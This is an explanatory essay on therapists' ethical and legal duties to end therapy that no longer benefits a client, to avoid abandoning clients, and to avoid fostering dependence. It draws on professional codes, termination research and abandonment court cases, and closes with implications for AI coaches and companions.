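# Duties to End Therapy and Avoid Fostering Dependence, and What They Imply for AI Coaches

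## How therapy and coaching end, and what dependence means

Psychotherapy is the treatment of psychological problems through regular conversation with a trained professional. Coaching takes much the same form but addresses goals and habits, not illness. In therapy, termination is the planned process by which a therapist and client end their professional relationship. Therapists must end therapy when the client no longer needs it or no longer benefits from it. They also must not abandon a client, which means ending or neglecting care the client still needs without adequate notice or help in finding other care. Some professional bodies add a duty to build the client's independence, out of concern that long-term help can leave a person less able to cope alone. AI systems now hold similar conversations, but the companies behind them do not belong to a profession with such rules.

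### Ethics codes and the fiduciary relationship

An ethics code is a set of written rules that a professional association adopts for its members. The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT) is fairly typical. The association's board brought it into force on January 1, 2026, and it binds all members and applicants for membership. Under both this code and the American Psychological Association's *2002 Ethics Code*, ignorance of a standard is no defense for breaking it. An ethics committee investigates complaints, and the AAMFT's committee completes its investigation even if the accused member resigns. The AAMFT separates its core values, which are aspirations, from its ethical standards, which members must follow. A complaint can therefore rest on a sentence about clients' independence only if that sentence is among the standards.

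Regulators also issue codes. The College of Registered Psychotherapists of Ontario (CRPO) requires its members to put the client's wellbeing first. For coaches, the coaching and mentoring association EMCC Global developed the *Global Code of Ethics* (2026) with 11 signatory bodies. Most countries do not license coaches, so a coach who joins no association is not bound by any code.

The American Psychological Association based its first ethics code, approved in 1952, on members' descriptions of real situations that had called for an ethical decision. Pope and Vetter (1992), in *Ethical Dilemmas Encountered by Members of the American Psychological Association*, repeated the exercise with a random sample of members. The 679 psychologists who replied described 703 troubling incidents, of which 97 concerned payment and only 5 concerned termination. The few termination incidents are weak evidence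 that endings go well, because the survey asked for troubling incidents, and a therapist who lets treatment drift on for years may never feel troubled by it.

The codes draw on a legal idea, the fiduciary relationship. Barnett and Coffman (2015), in *Termination and Abandonment*, take their definition from three earlier writers, in which one party accepts the trust of another and "agrees to act only in the entrustor's best interest". The duty is so strict because a client arrives in distress, tells the therapist things that few other people know, and usually cannot judge whether ten more sessions would help. The therapist can judge this better, but also earns the fee for those sessions. Catherine Hart, a clinical psychologist whose advice appears in the Australian Psychological Society's *How to manage the end of a therapeutic relationship*, says that most of her colleagues are contractors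 and that turning down work today may mean having none tomorrow.

The textbook chapter *The fiduciary relationship* distinguishes a client's needs, which the professional has a duty to address, from the client's wishes, which may not match any need. On this account, a client's wish to continue therapy is a reason to discuss it, but the therapist still has to work out whether continuing would help.

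### The kinds of ending

Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025), in *Termination of psychotherapy*, reviewed 67 empirical studies of how individual therapy with adults ends. Sometimes therapist and client agree that they have reached the goals, or they complete a number of sessions fixed in advance. Sometimes the therapist ends therapy because it is doing harm or calls for skills the therapist lacks, or because the therapist is retiring or finishing a training placement. Clients end it when they are satisfied, dissatisfied or want to try things on their own, and quite often they give no reason. Therapy can also end because of money or circumstance when both people would have continued. Barnett and Coffman classify endings due to the loss of a job or health insurance as client-initiated, which is a little odd because a client who can no longer pay has little choice.

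How common each kind of ending is depends on whom researchers ask. In one study in the review, which drew on therapists' reports, 66.1% of endings were mutual, outside factors caused 24.5%, clients started 6.9% and therapists 1.3%. Several other studies found that clients started around 60% or more. Clients and therapists also give different reasons for endings. In another study, 44% of clients said therapy had ended because they had reached their goals, against 25.8% of therapists. In a third, 56% of therapists opposed the ending when a client proposed it. A therapist may expect a relapse, and a client may say they reached their goals to be polite, so these differences don't necessarily reflect therapists' self-interest. Still, therapists and clients often disagree about whether the work is finished, and only the therapist stands to lose income when it ends.

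Many endings are unplanned. Greenberg, Norcross and Zimmerman, writing for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy in 2017, estimated that about 20% of clients leave early and without success.

### What a planned ending contains

Preparation for ending therapy can begin in the first sessions. In cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that teaches skills for changing thoughts and behavior, the therapist asks early on what the client wants to achieve and how long that might take, and returns to these questions as treatment goes on. Hart and her clients review progress every six months and decide whether to continue. Before ending therapy, she gives at least three or four sessions' notice, and ideally a couple of months to clients she has seen for years.

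The next step is pre-termination counseling, in which therapist and client review progress, plan for later difficulties and arrange referrals. Greenberg and his colleagues surveyed 65 expert therapists from six schools of therapy about 80 possible tasks for this phase and found wide agreement among the schools. The experts talk with clients about their feelings about the ending, including the sense of loss. They review what has improved and credit it to the client's own effort, discuss the risk of relapse and how the client would handle it, and plan how the client will practice new skills in ordinary life. Some schedule a break before therapy ends so that the client can try life without it while still able to return.

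Cognitive behavioral therapists typically space the sessions out as well, to every two weeks, then monthly, quarterly and half-yearly. This is called fading, which means reducing the amount or frequency of help step by step as the person takes over the work. If the client is moving to another therapist, Hart asks what the client wants her to pass on, invites the client to the handover, and writes the client a letter to keep that records their strengths, progress and remaining work. Few therapists treat the end as final. In one of the studies that Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed, 78% told clients they could return, and according to the review, two-thirds of clients get back in touch within three years.

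These practices rest mostly on professional consensus. The survey showed what experts do, but did not compare clients who got the full list with clients who got none of it. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that good endings go together with good outcomes, but a treatment that went well is also easier to end well. There is also no standard length for a planned ending. Therapists gave it about 8% of treatment in one study and about 17% in another.

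### Four things people call dependence

Arguments about dependence go wrong easily because the word covers several conditions, some of them harmless.

Frequent use is the most visible possible sign of dependence, but it doesn't establish dependence by itself. A woman who plans her day with a coach every morning, but plans it without trouble when the coach is away, is only a frequent user. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. They surveyed 114 adults a year after recording their motives for using AI. Those motives predicted later problems mainly through what people used AI for, above all managing their feelings, and much less through how often they used it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, likewise found that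 time-based measures poorly matched participants' own sense of being dependent.

Attachment is an emotional bond with the helper. An attached client may feel that her therapist really understands her and still make her own decisions. In *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) gave a trial questionnaire to 742 clients in treatment at a Dutch institution, expecting statements about closeness to indicate dependency. Clients who reported a close bond were only slightly more likely to agree that "I am dependent on my treatment" (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they had somewhat milder symptoms. The researchers concluded that the statements measured a normal, healthy relationship and dropped them. Attachment and dependency still overlap somewhat, since clients with a close bond also tended to dread losing contact.

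Some people need continuing care. A man with recurrent depression who sees his therapist once a month to keep from relapsing is in maintenance treatment, which aims to hold a gain or prevent relapse, with no promise of further improvement. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that some clients with severe or chronic conditions stay in therapy indefinitely. The reasons they list include recurring life crises, reliance on therapy and attachment to the relationship, so the length of treatment alone does not show why a client has stayed.

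Dependence in the strict sense is reliance on a helper that leaves a person less able or less willing to cope without that helper. A client who used to settle quarrels with his brother himself, but after two years of therapy will not phone him before asking the therapist what to say, has become dependent in this sense. The opposite is self-sufficiency, the ability to handle alone the problems that led the person to seek help. *Mostly harmless?*, an article on the adverse effects of psychotherapy, lists losing the ability to solve problems independently among the risks of intensive therapy, and bases this on clinical experience.

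The 18 statements that Geurtzen and colleagues kept in their questionnaire come closest to measuring dependence on a therapist. They cover submission to the therapist's judgment ("I present all my decisions to my therapist"), need for contact, and a belief that nothing else could help. Scores for that belief correlated with how dependent clients said they were at 0.60, more strongly than scores on the other two scales. The researchers suggest that a client with a good therapist may start to undervalue friends, family and their own abilities, much as research on couples finds that people in a relationship come to rate other possible partners lower. Their data cannot show that this happens, because each client in the main study answered only once. Distinguishing a person who has lost an ability from one who never had it requires measuring before the help begins and again later.

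### AI coaches and AI companions

An AI coach is an AI system that helps a person over many sessions with goals, habits, feelings or relationships. *GROW* (2026) describes one for students that combines chat with a dashboard where users can refine, pause or extend their goals. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) describes another, which ran on an OpenAI model with fixed instructions to act as a supportive, non-clinical coach. It exchanged 4,352 messages with 38 students in one week. Coaching bodies have started to write guidance for such products. In its *ICF AI Coaching Standards* (2024), the International Coaching Federation calls for a clear line between coaching and therapy.

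AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, are AI systems built for a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. They use the term emotional overreliance only for reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive or that reduces the user's autonomy, and do not regard attachment to an AI, or frequent use of one, as a problem in itself. In practice, AI coaches and companions overlap, and a general-purpose chatbot can serve as both.

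Companies that make AI coaches and companions earn money differently from therapists. A therapist charges by the session and has limited hours, so when one client finishes, someone on the waiting list can take the place. An AI company usually relies on subscriptions or advertising and can add users without turning anyone away, so when a user finishes and leaves, it loses a customer and frees no place for another. Advertising revenue depends on engagement, the amount of use, while flat monthly subscriptions depend on retention, the share of users still there after a given time. Under a flat subscription, very heavy use actually raises the company's computing costs. If developers also train the model to increase engagement, the commercial interest affects what the model says to users. A therapist also has to ask whether the work is still helping each client, whereas a company can serve millions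 without anyone asking that about a particular user.

Therapists agree that treatment should benefit the client and that nobody should abandon a client in need, but they disagree about dependence. Some want clients to learn to manage without help as soon as they can. Others hold that depending on the therapist for a time is part of how treatment works, and that some people will always need care. For AI coaches, people also disagree about whether the user, the system or the company that runs it should decide when to stop.

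## The duty to stop when the client no longer benefits

Most American codes for therapists contain a benefit test, the rule that therapy may continue only while the client needs it and gains from it. Under any of these codes, a therapist whose client is plainly getting worse should stop. The codes differ when the therapist cannot tell whether therapy is helping, because their wording differs on what must be clear before therapy may continue.

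### What the current codes require

The best-known version of this duty is Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Under paragraph (a), psychologists must end therapy when it becomes "reasonably clear" that the client no longer needs it, is not likely to benefit or is being harmed by it. Paragraph (b) permits them to end therapy when the client, or someone with whom the client has a relationship, threatens or endangers them. Paragraph (c) requires them to provide pre-termination counseling first and, where appropriate, suggest other providers, unless the actions of the client or of an outside payer such as an insurer make this impossible.

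The word "reasonably" matters because the code defines "reasonable" as "the prevailing professional judgment of psychologists engaged in similar activities in similar circumstances", given what the psychologist knew or should have known at the time. A therapist therefore cannot justify continuing treatment by sincerely believing that a breakthrough is near if most colleagues with the same facts would have stopped. Avoiding the facts is no defense either, because the definition includes what the therapist should have known.

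The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) sets the same three conditions for counselors, with "reasonably apparent" in place of "reasonably clear". Standard A.10.c in the 2026 draft of a new code keeps these conditions. It also lets counselors stop when a client does not pay the agreed fees, and it requires pre-termination counseling and, when necessary, a recommendation of other providers.

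The California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT) states the rule as a condition for continuing therapy. Under Standard 3.8 of its code (CAMFT, 2025), updated on December 6, 2025, therapists continually monitor their own effectiveness and continue "only so long as it is reasonably clear" that clients are benefiting. The AAMFT's 2015 code had an almost identical sentence. CAMFT's Standard 1.4 calls for sound clinical judgment in ending therapy and lists reasons that may justify it, including that the client is not benefiting. Standard 1.8 forbids therapists to maintain a relationship "solely for financial gain".

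Under the code of the National Association of Social Workers, social workers should end services that clients no longer require or that no longer serve clients' needs or interests. The code doesn't specify how clear this must be, so it gives social workers less guidance than the other codes do when the evidence is mixed.

### How the psychologists' wording changed

Under the American Psychological Association's 1981 ethics code, psychologists were to end a relationship when it was reasonably clear that the client was not benefiting, and to offer help in finding other assistance. The 1992 code, reprinted in the association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (1997), added two more grounds, that the client no longer needs the service and that continuing does harm. In 2002 the association replaced "is not benefiting" with "is not likely to benefit". Its 2010 and 2016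 amendments dealt with other standards, so the 2002 wording still stands.

Under the new phrase, the therapist has to judge whether the client is likely to benefit, rather than whether the client is benefiting now. If a client has gained nothing in ten sessions of a treatment that usually works slowly, the 1992 wording, read literally, required the therapist to stop, while the 2002 wording allows the therapist to continue because benefit is still likely. The 2002 wording can also require the therapist to stop where the 1992 wording did not. This happens when a client has improved a little every month but no competent colleague would expect further improvement.

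It is sensible to base the rule on whether the client will benefit from future sessions, since those are the sessions being decided on. But this also makes the rule easier to evade. A therapist can check records to see whether a client has improved so far, but an optimistic therapist can predict improvement at session 40 just as they could at session 10. The requirement that colleagues would share the forecast limits this somewhat.

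The 2002 revision also cut back the duties around ending therapy. The 1992 code required psychologists to discuss the client's views and needs before ending therapy for any reason, and to take reasonable steps to transfer the client if the client needed another provider immediately. Standard 10.10 omits both duties, along with the 1992 standard's opening sentence, which forbade psychologists to abandon clients. It adds an exception for outside payers and permission to stop when threatened.

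A less noticed change concerns money. Standard 1.15 of the 1992 code required psychologists to guard against "personal, financial, social, organizational, or political factors" that might lead them to misuse their influence, and an ethics committee could enforce it. The 2002 code moved that sentence to Principle A, one of the general principles, which are aspirational and should not be the basis for sanctions. The 2002 code still has an enforceable standard on conflicts of interest.

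### Revisions under way

Both associations are now rewriting their codes, and the counselors' revision is further along. The National Board for Certified Counselors reported in *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) that the goal was adoption at the Governing Board's fall 2026 meeting. The comment period ended on April 24. A few days earlier, PCA, a counselors' association, complained in *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026) that only 80 people had engaged with the draft by the time of the national conference. On its project page, *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), the American Counseling Association then promised the final text for the fall.

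It is unclear whether the board has adopted the draft. The press page of the American Counseling Association (2026) listed no adoption in late November, but this is only weak evidence that the draft hasn't been adopted, because the page consists largely of media mentions. The 2014 code probably still applies. Which version applies matters little for the benefit test, since the draft left the three conditions unchanged.

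Psychologists are revising their ethics code more slowly. They took comments on a December 2024 draft until March 2025. The Ethics Code Task Force (2025) reported receiving more than 2,650 comments and planned to release a second draft after working through them. The American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a program for its August 2026 convention, still included a session on the "current draft". In October, the front page of the association's *Welcome to APA's Portal for Comments* (2026) invited comments on a resolution about child maltreatment but not on an ethics code. Standard 10.10 therefore remains the rule for psychologists.

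### Two burdens of proof

When the evidence doesn't settle whether therapy is helping, the psychologists' and counselors' rule allows it to continue, while CAMFT's rule requires it to stop. Lawyers would call this a difference in the burden of proof.

| What the therapist can tell | Psychologists' and counselors' rule | CAMFT's Standard 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The client is clearly gaining and still needs help | May continue | May continue |
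| The client is clearly gaining but no longer needs help | Must end | May continue |
| It is unclear whether the client is gaining | May continue | Must end |
| The client is clearly not gaining and is unlikely to | Must end | Must end |

Rough numbers show how wide the disagreement is. None of the codes attaches a percentage to "reasonably clear", but suppose it means being at least 75% sure. A psychologist then has to stop only when the chance that the client will benefit has fallen to 25% or less. A CAMFT member has to stop as soon as the chance that the client is benefiting falls below 75%. For every client between 25% and 75%, the two rules give opposite answers. If "reasonably clear" means 90% sure, the range of disagreement grows to everything between 10% and 90%. The more certainty the word "clear" demands, the more the choice of rule decides the outcome. (This leaves aside that one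 rule asks about future benefit and the other about present benefit.)

CAMFT's rule is stricter in doubtful cases, but not in all cases. A client who has recovered from panic attacks and now uses her sessions to think through a career change may be benefiting a great deal. If she no longer needs the service, a psychologist must end therapy, but a CAMFT member does not have to, because Standard 3.8 depends only on whether she is benefiting.

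Read literally, Standard 3.8 would also end most therapies in the first weeks, when hardly any client is clearly better, and CAMFT can't have meant that. Under Standard 1.10 of the same code, treatment plans should have "a reasonable likelihood" of benefit, which concerns expected rather than current benefit. The code can therefore fairly be read as giving a therapist with a plausible plan some time before Standard 3.8 applies in full. Research on how quickly clients improve should determine how much time.

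The burden of proof also affects what therapists try to find out. If a psychologist never measures progress, lack of benefit may never become clear, and the therapy can continue. The clause about what the psychologist "should have" known only partly addresses this, and only after a complaint. A CAMFT member who never measures progress cannot show that the client is benefiting, and so has no basis for continuing. CAMFT's version has the advantage of giving the therapist, who has the best access to the evidence, a reason to collect it. But some benefits are hard to show, and clients who receive those would lose a therapy that works.

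### A client after 40 sessions

Suppose a woman starts weekly therapy for depression. Before each session she fills in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. She scored 16 at the start. Ten months and 40 sessions later she scores 16 again, and her score has never been below 14 or above 18. She pays $150 a session, calls it the best hour of her week, and wants to stay. She has also kept her job throughout, whereas she lost one during an earlier, untreated depression.

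Under Standard 10.10, the therapist has to judge whether the client is likely to benefit, since she still needs help (a score of 16 means substantial symptoms) and nothing suggests that therapy is harming her. Her scores have been flat for 40 sessions, which is a strong reason to expect no change from 40 more of the same kind. But the therapist can argue that therapy has kept her from getting worse, and the fact that she kept her job is some evidence for that. The therapist may continue if colleagues would find this argument plausible, because lack of benefit is then not reasonably clear, but must stop if most of them would have changed course at session 20. The 1992 wording would have left less room to continue, since the therapist could not have pointed to benefits still to come.

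Under CAMFT's Standard 3.8, the same facts would lead the therapist to end therapy. To continue, the therapist would have to show that the client is benefiting now. Her scores do not show this, and neither does her fondness for the sessions. The job could have several explanations, such as a kinder manager or a milder illness. Therapy might well be helping her, but that is not reasonably clear.

Neither rule lets the therapist simply cancel the next appointment. The therapist would first show her the scores and ask how she reads them. She may say that the questionnaire misses what has changed, for instance that she now argues with her mother without being distraught for a week afterwards. The therapist could check this new evidence against the goals they set at the beginning. They would then discuss alternatives, such as a different kind of therapy, a group or a doctor's opinion on medication.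 Under the CAMFT code, therapists should discuss treatment alternatives, including ones that insurance does not cover. If therapy is to end, they would use the remaining sessions to plan for difficult periods and arrange her first appointment elsewhere.

The therapist and client might instead agree to try a new method for eight more sessions and write down in advance what would count as improvement. Standard 10.10 clearly permits this. It is less clear that Standard 3.8 does, but a short trial is easier to defend than an abrupt stop because the CAMFT code also calls for undisrupted care and for plans with a reasonable likelihood of benefit. If the eight sessions change nothing, both rules favor ending therapy, since the therapist has tried two approaches and has little reason to expect the second to work.

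The client may also refuse every referral. Under the counselors' draft, a counselor who lacks the competence to help must suggest suitable alternatives, and if the client declines them, the counselor must "discontinue the relationship" anyway. That provision covers lack of competence, whereas this therapist may be competent but not getting results. Still, the three conditions in A.10.c contain no exception for a client who turns down referrals, so her refusal cannot by itself make continued counseling permissible.

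### The case for stopping

Another 40 sessions would take $6,000 and 40 hours from the client in the example, and someone with depression may have little money or time to spare. If an insurer pays, other people bear the cost. Each session also takes an hour that could go to someone on the waiting list. Principle D of the psychologists' code entitles everyone to access the benefits of psychology, but the benefit test concerns only the client being treated.

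Missing out on a better treatment may harm her more than losing the money. People who don't respond to one treatment sometimes respond to another, but a client who is already in therapy tends not to look for one. Even if she does look, a second therapist may well decline to take her on until she leaves the first, because under the CAMFT code therapists generally do not duplicate services for someone who is already seeing another psychotherapist.

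Continuing therapy also implies that the therapist expects it to help. A client who cannot judge this herself will reasonably take another appointment as a sign that the therapist thinks it is worthwhile. If the therapist privately doubts it, the client is paying for sessions in the hope of a benefit that the therapist does not expect. She may also conclude that the fault is hers, or that her depression is untreatable, when ten months have shown only that one approach with one therapist did not work. Long treatment without results could also strengthen her belief that nothing else would help, a belief that Geurtzen and colleagues linked to dependence.

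Therapists also have a financial reason to continue, since a contented client who wants to stay will keep paying. This can influence even a therapist who isn't greedy, because when the evidence is mixed, the hopeful interpretation is also the profitable one. A rule that makes therapists ask whether the client still benefits works against that incentive. It doesn't assume that therapists are greedy, just as a rule that makes judges step aside from their relatives' cases doesn't assume that judges are corrupt.

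CAMFT's Standard 1.8 prohibits keeping a client "solely" for money, which makes it narrow. A therapist who keeps a client mostly for the income, but also thinks the sessions might do some good, does not break it. Proving that money was the only reason would also be very hard. A broader standard in the same code forbids therapists to use their relationships with clients to further their own interests. Standard 3.8 is probably more useful than either, since an ethics committee can apply it by asking whether the client was benefiting, without establishing the therapist's motive. CAMFT also addresses the opposite incentive by requiring members to avoid contracts that reward them for withholding or limiting necessary care, as an insurer's contract might.

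### What counts as benefit

None of these standards defines "benefit". It could mean fewer symptoms, a better working life, progress toward the client's own goals, not getting worse, or feeling understood for an hour a week. The client in the example feels understood but doesn't have fewer symptoms, so whether the therapy is beneficial depends on the definition. If therapists may choose the definition after seeing the results, almost any therapy will count as beneficial.

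The vagueness is partly deliberate. According to the psychologists' code, modifiers such as "reasonably" leave room for professional judgment and guard against rigid rules that would soon be outdated. A fixed definition of benefit would also be wrong in some cases. If benefit meant falling symptom scores, maintenance treatment would not count as beneficial, because the scores of a client who stays well don't fall.

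It is better to define benefit for each client before the results are in. The CAMFT code calls for therapist and client to develop and review plans that fit the client's goals, and the counselors' draft calls for them to review together whether the plan is still effective. If the plan from the first month aims for a score below 10 and a return to seeing friends, they can check at session 40 whether the client has met those goals. If the plan is to prevent another relapse, stable scores count as success.

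This works only if the goal in the plan stays the same. A therapist can change the goal at session 39 from "recover from depression" to "have a supportive space", and every later session will then count as a success. Such a change is sometimes honest, because people learn in therapy that they want something other than what they came for. CAMFT members must document major changes to a treatment plan, so someone who later reads the file could at least see that the goal changed after the client's scores failed to improve.

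### Therapists judging their own work

In most cases, only the therapist judges whether the client still benefits. Therapists are then assessing their own work, with their own income at stake. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that many therapists also oppose endings that clients propose, so the judgment may depend on someone already inclined to continue.

The standard reply is that "reasonable" means what colleagues would judge reasonable, and CAMFT's introduction says that ethical behavior has to satisfy the judgment of one's peers as well as the therapist's own. But those peers share the therapist's interest in keeping clients. If most psychologists in private practice keep clients for years without results, then doing so is close to reasonable by definition. Peer judgment can catch a therapist who is out of line with the profession, but it is much less useful against a habit that the whole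 profession has.

Outside evidence is a better safeguard. Questionnaires that the client fills in do not depend on the therapist's impression, and a consultant who reads the file has no financial stake in whether therapy continues. Both help only if the therapist seeks them out or a rule requires them. CAMFT has such a rule, which requires members to continually monitor their effectiveness but does not specify how.

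Enforcement does little to support the duty to stop, because ethics committees depend mainly on complaints, and a client who loves her sessions will not complain that they continued. The duty therefore relies heavily on the therapist's conscience, which makes the burden of proof important. A conscientious therapist who has to justify continuing will check more often whether the client is still benefiting than one who has to justify stopping.

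### Clients who want to stay

Under the CAMFT code, members also respect the right of clients "to remain in" the relationship, and under the counselors' draft, counselors respect clients' freedom to remain. Yet both documents can require therapy to end when the client wants to continue. If the codes are read literally, the woman in the example has a right to remain in a therapy that her therapist has a duty to end.

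The usual way to reconcile the two is to read the right as protection against pressure. A therapist may not push the client into therapy, keep her there or drive her out for reasons unrelated to her care. But the right does not let her require a professional to continue a treatment that isn't working, just as a patient's right to refuse an operation does not let him insist on one. The American Psychological Association's draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) tells psychologists to avoid coercion, but it also states that "perceived negative outcomes" of their professional decisions do not constitute harm. On that view, the client's disappointment at an ending would not by itself make the ending wrong.

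This is persuasive when continuing would do harm, but less so when it would merely do no measurable good. Adults pay for piano lessons for years without getting better at the piano, and nobody thinks the teacher must stop. But a therapy client came for treatment of an illness, and she trusts the therapist to tell her whether it is working. Her wish to stay deserves more weight once she knows that her scores aren't improving, that other treatments exist and that the therapist doubts more of the same will help. CAMFT's code calls for giving clients this kind of information before significant decisions. Without it, a client may stay because she assumes the therapist expects her to recover.

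The weight of that informed choice again depends on the burden of proof. When the evidence of benefit is unclear, Standard 10.10 lets a psychologist continue or stop, so the client's wish can settle the matter. CAMFT's Standard 3.8 has no exception for a well-informed client who wants to go on, so her wish can count only as evidence of benefit. She may make the benefit clear enough for therapy to continue if she can say what the sessions change in the rest of her week, but if she can say only that she would miss them, a CAMFT member has to begin ending therapy.

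## The duty not to abandon a client

The therapist in the example may be right to end therapy and still do it badly. The client is still depressed and needs care from someone. If the therapist tells her at the end of a session that it was their last, and gives her nobody else to call, the therapist has abandoned her, even if the decision to stop was sound.

### Why continuity matters

An abrupt ending can undo much of what a client gained in therapy. Therapist and client use the last sessions to plan for a relapse, so a client who loses them leaves without a plan. She then has to look for a new therapist while still ill, wait for a first appointment and retell her history. During those weeks nobody is checking whether she is getting worse, which is most dangerous for clients who have been suicidal.

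When a therapist leaves, the client can also lose more than the therapist, who has other clients but may be the only person who knows this client's whole story. Barnett and Coffman write that clients may feel sad, confused and anxious after such an ending, or blame themselves for it. One reader commented under their article that a therapist had ended two and a half years of therapy by email, and that a feeling of abandonment the reader already struggled with daily now seemed unbearable. Comments like this can't show how often it happens, but *Time to Say Goodbye*, published by the American Board of Professional Psychology, says abandonment is the most common complaint about endings that the psychologist starts.

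A good ending can itself also help the client. Griffin (2017), a staff attorney at CAMFT, writes in a guide for therapists that the end of therapy may be the first time a client has had a relationship end without trauma.

### Three court cases

American courts worked out the law of abandonment in lawsuits against doctors, and writers on therapy ethics apply the same rule to therapists.

*Capps v. Valk* (1962), a Kansas Supreme Court case, concerned part of a drain tube left in a patient after surgery. In December 1955 William Valk, a specialist, removed a stone from between Cecile Capps's left kidney and her bladder and left a rubber drain tube about ten inches long in the opening. He told a resident to take it out on the tenth day. The resident instead clipped it off level with the skin, and nobody at the hospital removed the rest. Valk looked at the incision, thought it satisfactory and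 discharged her. At home the wound kept draining and she was in pain most of the time. The trial judge ruled for Valk after hearing only her evidence. The supreme court held that this was an error and that Valk had to answer her case, but it did not find him liable.

The court also stated the rule, quoted in later cases, that a patient engages a doctor for the whole illness. The relationship lasts until both agree to end it, the patient dismisses the doctor or the patient no longer needs the doctor's services. A doctor may withdraw sooner, but must first give the patient due notice and "ample opportunity to secure other medical attendance of his own choice". The duty depends on the patient's need, so a doctor who believes the work is finished still has a duty to a patient with a tube in her side.

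The Kansas Supreme Court's *Collins v. Meeker* (1967) is closer to what people usually mean by abandonment. Billy Collins was still in pain after two operations on his groin. By Collins's account, his surgeon, George Mastio, discharged him in August 1963, said he was sick of the whole deal, and told him to get help the best way he could. Collins consulted another doctor within days, and later that month a surgeon removed his left testicle. The trial court ruled for Mastio without a trial, but the supreme court sent the case against him back, reasoning that the *Capps* rule applied even though Collins may have gone without a doctor for only a short time. It did not find that Mastio had abandoned Collins, because nobody had yet tested Collins's account at trial. The case implies that a doctor who gives no notice cannot defend himself by pointing out that the patient found help quickly.

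In *Sparks v. Hicks* (1996), the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled for a doctor who had refused to continue treating a patient. David Hicks had planned to operate on Betty Sparks's herniated disk on August 7, 1992, but called it off that day because he was still waiting for another doctor's opinion on whether it was safe. He proposed to send her home and operate the next week. Her son was furious and threatened to call her lawyer. Hicks decided that this had destroyed the trust he needed to operate, and he refused to keep treating her. He gave her the names of four doctors and spoke to two of them, who agreed to see her the following week. Sparks told her lawyer that Hicks had never discussed the problem with her, but a nurse's note from that day recorded her asking for the phone number of one of the four doctors.

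The court held unanimously that Hicks had given reasonable notice and that Sparks had ample opportunity to find other care. It added that nothing suggested she was at a critical stage of treatment or that her condition was life-threatening. Hicks left within a day, over a quarrel, so the decision suggests that a doctor can withdraw quickly, and for reasons that have little to do with the patient's health, if a replacement is available and the patient can safely wait. The court cited decisions from seven jurisdictions besides Kansas that also require notice and an opportunity to find other care.

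Barnett and Coffman read more into the three cases. They say the rulings make clear that clinicians need not continue treatment they judge is no longer in the client's best interests. That is sensible advice, but the courts in *Collins* and *Sparks* did not decide whether more treatment would have benefited the patient. They let doctors withdraw for almost any reason and set conditions only on how they did so.

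### What counts as abandonment

Under these cases, a professional abandons a person by ending the relationship while the person still needs care, without giving them both a warning and a real chance to find someone else. Many unhappy endings are not abandonment. A therapist who tells a client in March that therapy will stop in May, suggests three colleagues and helps arrange the first appointment has not abandoned the client, even if the client asks to stay.

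The amount of notice needed depends on the client. Griffin reports that many therapists aim for 60 to 90 days, and that clients in long-term treatment may need more. Sparks had almost no warning but could see a new doctor the next week. The best measure is probably how long the client will take to find someone suitable, so a month may be plenty in a large city but far too short in a rural county.

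Griffin advises therapists not to assume that a client who stops coming has ended therapy. If she misses several sessions or says she is taking a break, the therapist may still be responsible for her. The therapist should contact her to find out whether she has ended therapy and, if she does not respond, tell her the date on which it will count as over.

Courts and ethics codes draw the line between abandonment and neglect in different places. In *Dicke v. Graves* (1983), a patient with broken dental bridgework could eat only soft food. Her husband delivered a letter to her dentist and the couple phoned two or three times, but the dentist did not respond for about a month. She went to another dentist, and a jury found for her on a claim of abandonment. The Kansas Court of Appeals reversed the verdict because the first dentist had never withdrawn. His delay and inattention were, if anything,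 negligence, which is a separate claim from abandonment.

Standard 1.7 of the CAMFT code, by contrast, prohibits therapists from abandoning or neglecting clients. Barnett and Coffman consider it abandonment when a therapist cannot be reached in a client's crisis and has not arranged for anyone to cover. An ethics committee could therefore discipline a therapist for the kind of silence that did not amount to abandonment in *Dicke*.

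Definitions also differ on whether the client has to come to harm. *How to avoid abandonment claims when terminating care* (2023), an article in *Current Psychiatry*, defines abandonment as ending treatment with someone who still needs it, has no suitable substitute and suffers damage as a result. The American Counseling Association, in the glossary to its 2026 draft, requires only that an "inappropriate ending or arbitrary termination" put the client at risk. Suppose a counselor drops a client by text message, and the client finds a better counselor the same week. The client has no claim under the article's definition, but the counselor may still have broken the draft rule, since the client was at risk when the message arrived. The draft definition is a better guide for conduct because a counselor has to decide how to end therapy before knowing whether the client will be harmed.

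### How the duty fits with the duty to stop

A therapist who has a duty to end therapy also has a duty not to abandon the client, which concerns how therapy ends. The therapist can usually satisfy both by giving notice and using the remaining weeks to find the client other care. Some therapists nevertheless keep clients because they fear a complaint of abandonment. Barnett and Coffman consider this a misunderstanding, because therapists have no duty to treat clients indefinitely and do not need a client's permission to stop. The misunderstanding is also suspect because therapists earn money from the clients they keep.

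Therapists who spend years ignoring the duty to stop make a good ending much harder. Griffin describes therapies that run for several years without clear goals and with few notes on progress. When the therapist finally proposes an ending, the client is angry and unprepared and may take it as a personal rejection. It can be worse if the therapist has taken on a parental role and the client has grown dependent. By then the therapist can either continue a therapy that has no purpose or end it in a way that hurts the client. Talking regularly about progress from the first months avoids much of this, because the client can then see the ending coming.

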